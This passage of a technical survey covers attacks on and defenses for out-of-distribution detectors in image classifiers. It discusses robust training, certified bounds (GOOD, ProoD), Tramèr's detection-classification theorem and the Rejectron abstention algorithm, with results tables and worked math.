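The two halves of the formula correspond to different harms. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a mailbox altered slightly so that the detector accepts it as familiar and the classifier labels it as a stop sign. An adversary can also alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system doesn't respond to it.

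They found that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 could make common detectors mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. The table gives averages over six sets of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR10 as the familiar set. Each cell shows AUROC, then recall at a false positive rate of 5%. For the right-hand column, they altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Unaltered images | Altered by up to 1/255 |
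|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.916 / 48% | 0.103 / 0.02% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.885 / 69% | 0.325 / 10% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 / 96% | 0.251 / 0.01% |
| Robust training, familiar images only | 0.872 / 33% | 0.667 / 2% |
| Robust training plus unaltered outliers | 0.978 / 90% | 0.784 / 11% |
| Robust training on both | 0.983 / 95% | 0.913 / 46% |

An AUROC of 0.103 means that the detector scored an altered picture of a familiar class as less familiar than an altered picture of something new about 90% of the time.

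The last three rows show what robust training recovered. It replaces each training image with the worst version the researchers can find within the allowed distance. Chen and colleagues applied this to both parts of the outlier exposure loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\max_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\max_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x'+\delta), u)$$

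The network must correctly classify every slightly altered version of a familiar image and have low confidence on every slightly altered version of an outlier. Using altered outliers instead of unaltered ones raised recall on altered images from 11% to 46%. Rescaling the confidence score raised recall further to 58%, with an AUROC of 0.927.

The benefit of robust training depends on the task. When the familiar images were traffic signs and the unfamiliar ones looked nothing like them, the best robust detector had an AUROC of 0.990 under the same small changes, and even ordinary outlier exposure had 0.961. With CIFAR100 as the familiar set, the best robust detector had an AUROC of only 0.666 and a recall of 11.5%.

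OOD detectors mostly miss images altered to fool the classifier rather than the detector. At thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR10 images, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this is correct behavior, because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat and so belongs to a familiar class. That seems right by definition, but a designer worried about this kind of alteration still needs another defense.

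### Stronger tests of the defenses

A defense that withstands one kind of search may fail against a better one. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the existing defenses with changes of up to 8/255, a common standard for CIFAR10. Almost all of them did worse than chance when the adversary could alter both familiar and unfamiliar images.

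Detectors had looked better in earlier evaluations partly because some of those evaluations searched for images that fooled the classifier and then tested the detector on them. One defense had an AUROC of 0.813 in this kind of test, but 0.544 when the search targeted the detector itself. Other evaluations allowed only very small changes to the images, or changed only the unfamiliar ones.

The paper also proposes a defense, ATD, which uses the features of a network already trained to classify altered images correctly. A second network generates features that imitate those of unfamiliar inputs, and a third learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The third network trains on altered familiar images, altered real outliers, and the imitations. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR10 as the familiar set.

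| Method | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Chen and colleagues' robust training, maximum softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector with the best score on unaltered images had the worst possible score when both sets were altered, so a designer can't use ordinary benchmarks to predict which detector will resist an adversary. ATD did much better than the alternatives, but its score of 0.693 is still low for a safety component. With CIFAR100 as the familiar set, its score fell to 0.553, barely better than guessing.

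Most of ATD's robustness depended on taking its features from a robustly trained network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that network with one trained in the ordinary way, the AUROC with both sets altered fell to 0.029.

Even careful tests can only show that a particular search found no input that defeats the defense. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested four published networks from two earlier defenses, whose developers had reported nearly perfect results for changes of 8/255. Three of the four had almost no robustness to changes about a third as large. The same problem arises with language models, since good results on past prompts are weak evidence of how a model will handle prompts that someone found by searching for failures.

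### An upper bound on confidence

A certificate avoids this problem by bounding what any search within the allowed distance could find. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a training method that provides such bounds around unfamiliar images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the method guaranteed that a CIFAR10 classifier's confidence stayed below 22.7% for every image within a distance of 0.01. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

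The bound comes from tracking intervals instead of single values through the network. Take a unit with weights (1, −2) and a bias of 0.5, and give it the input (0.2, 0.4). If each input value may change by 0.1, the first lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The unit's value is highest when the input with the positive weight is as large as possible and the input with the negative weight is as small as possible:

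$$1(0.3) - 2(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.2$$

The opposite choice gives the lowest value:

$$1(0.1) - 2(0.5) + 0.5 = -0.4$$

After the ReLU, the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The next layer takes these intervals as its inputs, and so on up to the class scores.

The resulting intervals are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference between them is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width can build up over many layers, so the method works best in shallow networks trained to keep the intervals narrow.

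At the last layer, what matters is how far one class score can exceed another. If $\overline{g}_{kl}$ is an upper bound on the score of class $k$ minus the score of class $l$, then

$$\text{confidence} \leq \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\overline{g}_{kl}}}$$

If no class among ten can lead any other by more than 1, the confidence is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23%. GOOD trains the network to reduce these bounds on a large set of outliers, much as outlier exposure reduces the confidence itself. On CIFAR10, applying the bounds to all the outliers made the network unconfident on familiar images too, because some outliers showed familiar classes. Applying them to only the easiest 80% of the outliers gave a better balance.

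The guarantees also held for kinds of image that the network had not seen in training. For a classifier of house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.97 on three sets of unfamiliar photographs, so no permitted change to those photographs could lower it below that. The guarantee was weaker for a CIFAR10 classifier. With CIFAR100 as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 0.856 on unchanged images, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.423.

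### How small the certified regions are

The certified distance was 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR10, or about 8 and 2.5 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. Changes of 0.01 are hardly visible. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes many pixel values by far more, so the certificate for the chimpanzee photograph doesn't cover a slightly shifted copy.

Real adversaries don't have to keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes people who distribute explicit images and evade filters with conspicuous distortions. They only need the picture to remain recognizable to a person. A certificate that covers only tiny changes doesn't protect against such distortions.

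The certificates also only limit how familiar an adversary can make an unfamiliar image look. An adversary could still make the system reject a familiar image, such as a real stop sign.

### Adding a certified detector to an ordinary classifier

GOOD's shallow networks were less accurate than the best classifiers. Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by splitting the work in a method called ProoD. A small network, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar. A larger network, trained with outlier exposure and free of any restriction on its design, gives class probabilities $p_f(y|x)$. The system combines them:

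$$p(y|x) = q(x)\,p_f(y|x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the same kind of mixture as in TrustMix, with equal probabilities as the fallback. Even if an adversary makes the large network completely certain, the combined confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,q_{\max} + \frac{1}{K}$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the upper bound on $q$ near the image. With ten classes and $q_{\max} = 0.2$, the limit is 28%.

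ProoD classified 94.99% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. The table gives ProoD's AUROCs for unfamiliar images changed by up to 0.01.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No changes | Lowest found by search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
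| Nine types of animal | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Nine types of animal | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so better mathematics could improve the guarantees for these networks only slightly. The guarantees are weak because the networks themselves are fragile.

They are weaker still at any particular threshold. If the system accepts 95% of familiar images, the certificate can't rule out an adversary getting 99.9% to 100% of unfamiliar ones accepted, and the researchers' own searches got at least 98.7% accepted. The AUROC doesn't reflect this. For example, an altered image with a confidence of 90% still ranks below the many familiar images at 99%, which helps the AUROC, but it passes if the threshold is 70%.

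The small network has a better guarantee by itself. With animals as the familiar images, its guaranteed recall was 32% to 36% on flowers, aircraft and cars. But its recall on unaltered images was only 41% to 49%, compared with 81% to 100% for the full system. Designers who want a guarantee at a usable threshold therefore have to accept a much worse detector for ordinary inputs. The paper's title describes the guarantee as "almost for free", which is true of classification accuracy but not of this loss of recall.

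### Trained-in defaults are no safer

The drift toward a constant output also fails when an adversary chooses the input. Kang and colleagues report altered digits as an exception. These digits were less familiar than ordinary ones by their measure, but the network's features grew larger in every layer instead of shrinking.

Kang and colleagues suggest that searching for a harmful change to an image pushes it toward directions in which the network's weights respond strongly. This fits their account of the drift as a loss of signal, since an adversary can look for an unfamiliar input that produces a strong signal. A network that abstains only when its signal fades would probably not abstain on such an input.

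The test used one small classifier, but larger networks show the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' tests, tiny changes to the input eliminated nearly all of outlier exposure's recall. Its detector uses the network's own confidence, so the trained-in default and the detector fail together. Robust training repaired the detector by making the default harder to disturb.

ProoD provably avoids the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues found in scaled-up inputs, as long as one condition holds. The values entering the last layer of its small network can't be negative, and the design forces all the weights on them to be negative. If at least one of those values keeps growing as the input is scaled up, the familiarity score falls without limit, $q$ goes to zero, and the probability of every class goes to $1/K$. This condition held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. Like the theorem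 by Hein and colleagues, the guarantee matters less for photographs than for inputs with an unlimited range.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Computing time aside, detecting an altered image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, though many researchers had hoped it would be much easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands alterations up to a given distance from the original image can be turned into a classifier, possibly a much slower one, that withstands alterations up to half that distance.

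In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also decline. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or declines. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never declines and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

1. Give the altered image $\hat{x}$ to the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
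2. If it declines, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds is also close to the original:

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

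The detector is robust at that distance and accepted $x'$, so the label it gave $x'$ must be right. A similar argument shows that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be converted into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The proof resembles the standard proof that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector that is better than any practical classifier. Tramèr argues, from experience rather than proof, that this gap is unlikely to help detectors much, because the robustness of classifiers seems limited by the amount of training data, not by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

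The result can be used to check published claims. One CIFAR10 detector reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75% at a straight-line distance of 2.9 between images. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of altered images, and stronger tests later broke many of them.

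When robustness is proved, the results for classification and detection are close. A certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR10 against perturbations of up to 4/255. By the theorem, this implies that a slow detector exists with 39% accuracy at 8/255. The certified detector that other researchers built had 37%.

For small changes to familiar inputs, then, a designer shouldn't expect a detector to make up for a fragile model. The theorem doesn't cover the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, because there is no correct label to recover. Certification reduced accuracy less when it was applied around unfamiliar images. On CIFAR10, GOOD's classification accuracy was 90.1%. Using the same interval method to certify correct labels around familiar images had left a classifier with 71.2% accuracy on unaltered images. This is probably because the network's confidence only has to stay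 low around an unfamiliar image, while around a familiar one the right class has to score higher than all the others.

### Guarantees for any input at all

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary submit any input, with no limit on distance. They show that a useful guarantee is still possible if the learner may abstain and can see the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

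Abstention and the batch are both necessary. Without abstention, the adversary can submit inputs so far from the training data that nothing determines their labels. The adversary can also find one error and repeat it if there is no batch. This second problem affects a trained-in default and a fixed detector equally, because their responses are set before the adversary chooses the inputs.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

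The method limits errors because the true rule is one of the candidates. If $h$ were wrong on many of the inputs it still answered, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. An adversary who submits 3,000 copies of one input that $h$ gets wrong creates such a disagreement. The method also rarely abstains on familiar inputs, because they resemble the training examples, which it never rejects.

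With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, two shares are each at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. One is the share of the test batch that the system answers wrongly. The other is the share of the original familiar inputs, before any tampering, that it would decline. The number $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is: it is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive inside some interval, negative outside" have a VC dimension of 2.

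For such intervals, 10,000 training examples and a $\delta$ of 1%, the limit is about 7.6%. If an adversary replaces 3,000 of 10,000 test inputs, the system gives at most about 760 wrong answers and declines at most about 760 of the 7,000 unchanged inputs. It may decline all 3,000 replacements. The adversary can therefore still cause refusals, but not many wrong answers.

Flexible models need much more data. With a VC dimension of a million, which is small for a modern neural network, a limit of 10% would require nearly 7 billion training examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slow improvement with $n$ is unavoidable for some classes of rules. They also show that if even the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, so a 1% error rate could become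 a combined rate of something like 10%.

The guarantee also requires the correct rule to stay the same after training, which fits the coffee robot fairly well. Rejectron looks for rules that agree about clear counters but disagree about breaking a vase, so it would abstain if vases were common in the batch. But it could ignore a single vase among thousands of counters, because one error barely affects the total. The guarantee limits only how often the system is wrong, so it doesn't limit the damage from that one error.

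A variant of the algorithm uses no labels and works with any classifier, much like a separate detector. It looks for pairs of rules that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture that included capitals. In another, they put many copies of the examples it got wrong in the test set. The simplest version of this variant kept accuracy high, and the inputs it declined to classify were mostly capitals or these repeated examples.

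Waiting for a batch is practical only for some systems. A website can check a day's uploads together and remove images later, but a car has to respond to each stop sign as it appears.
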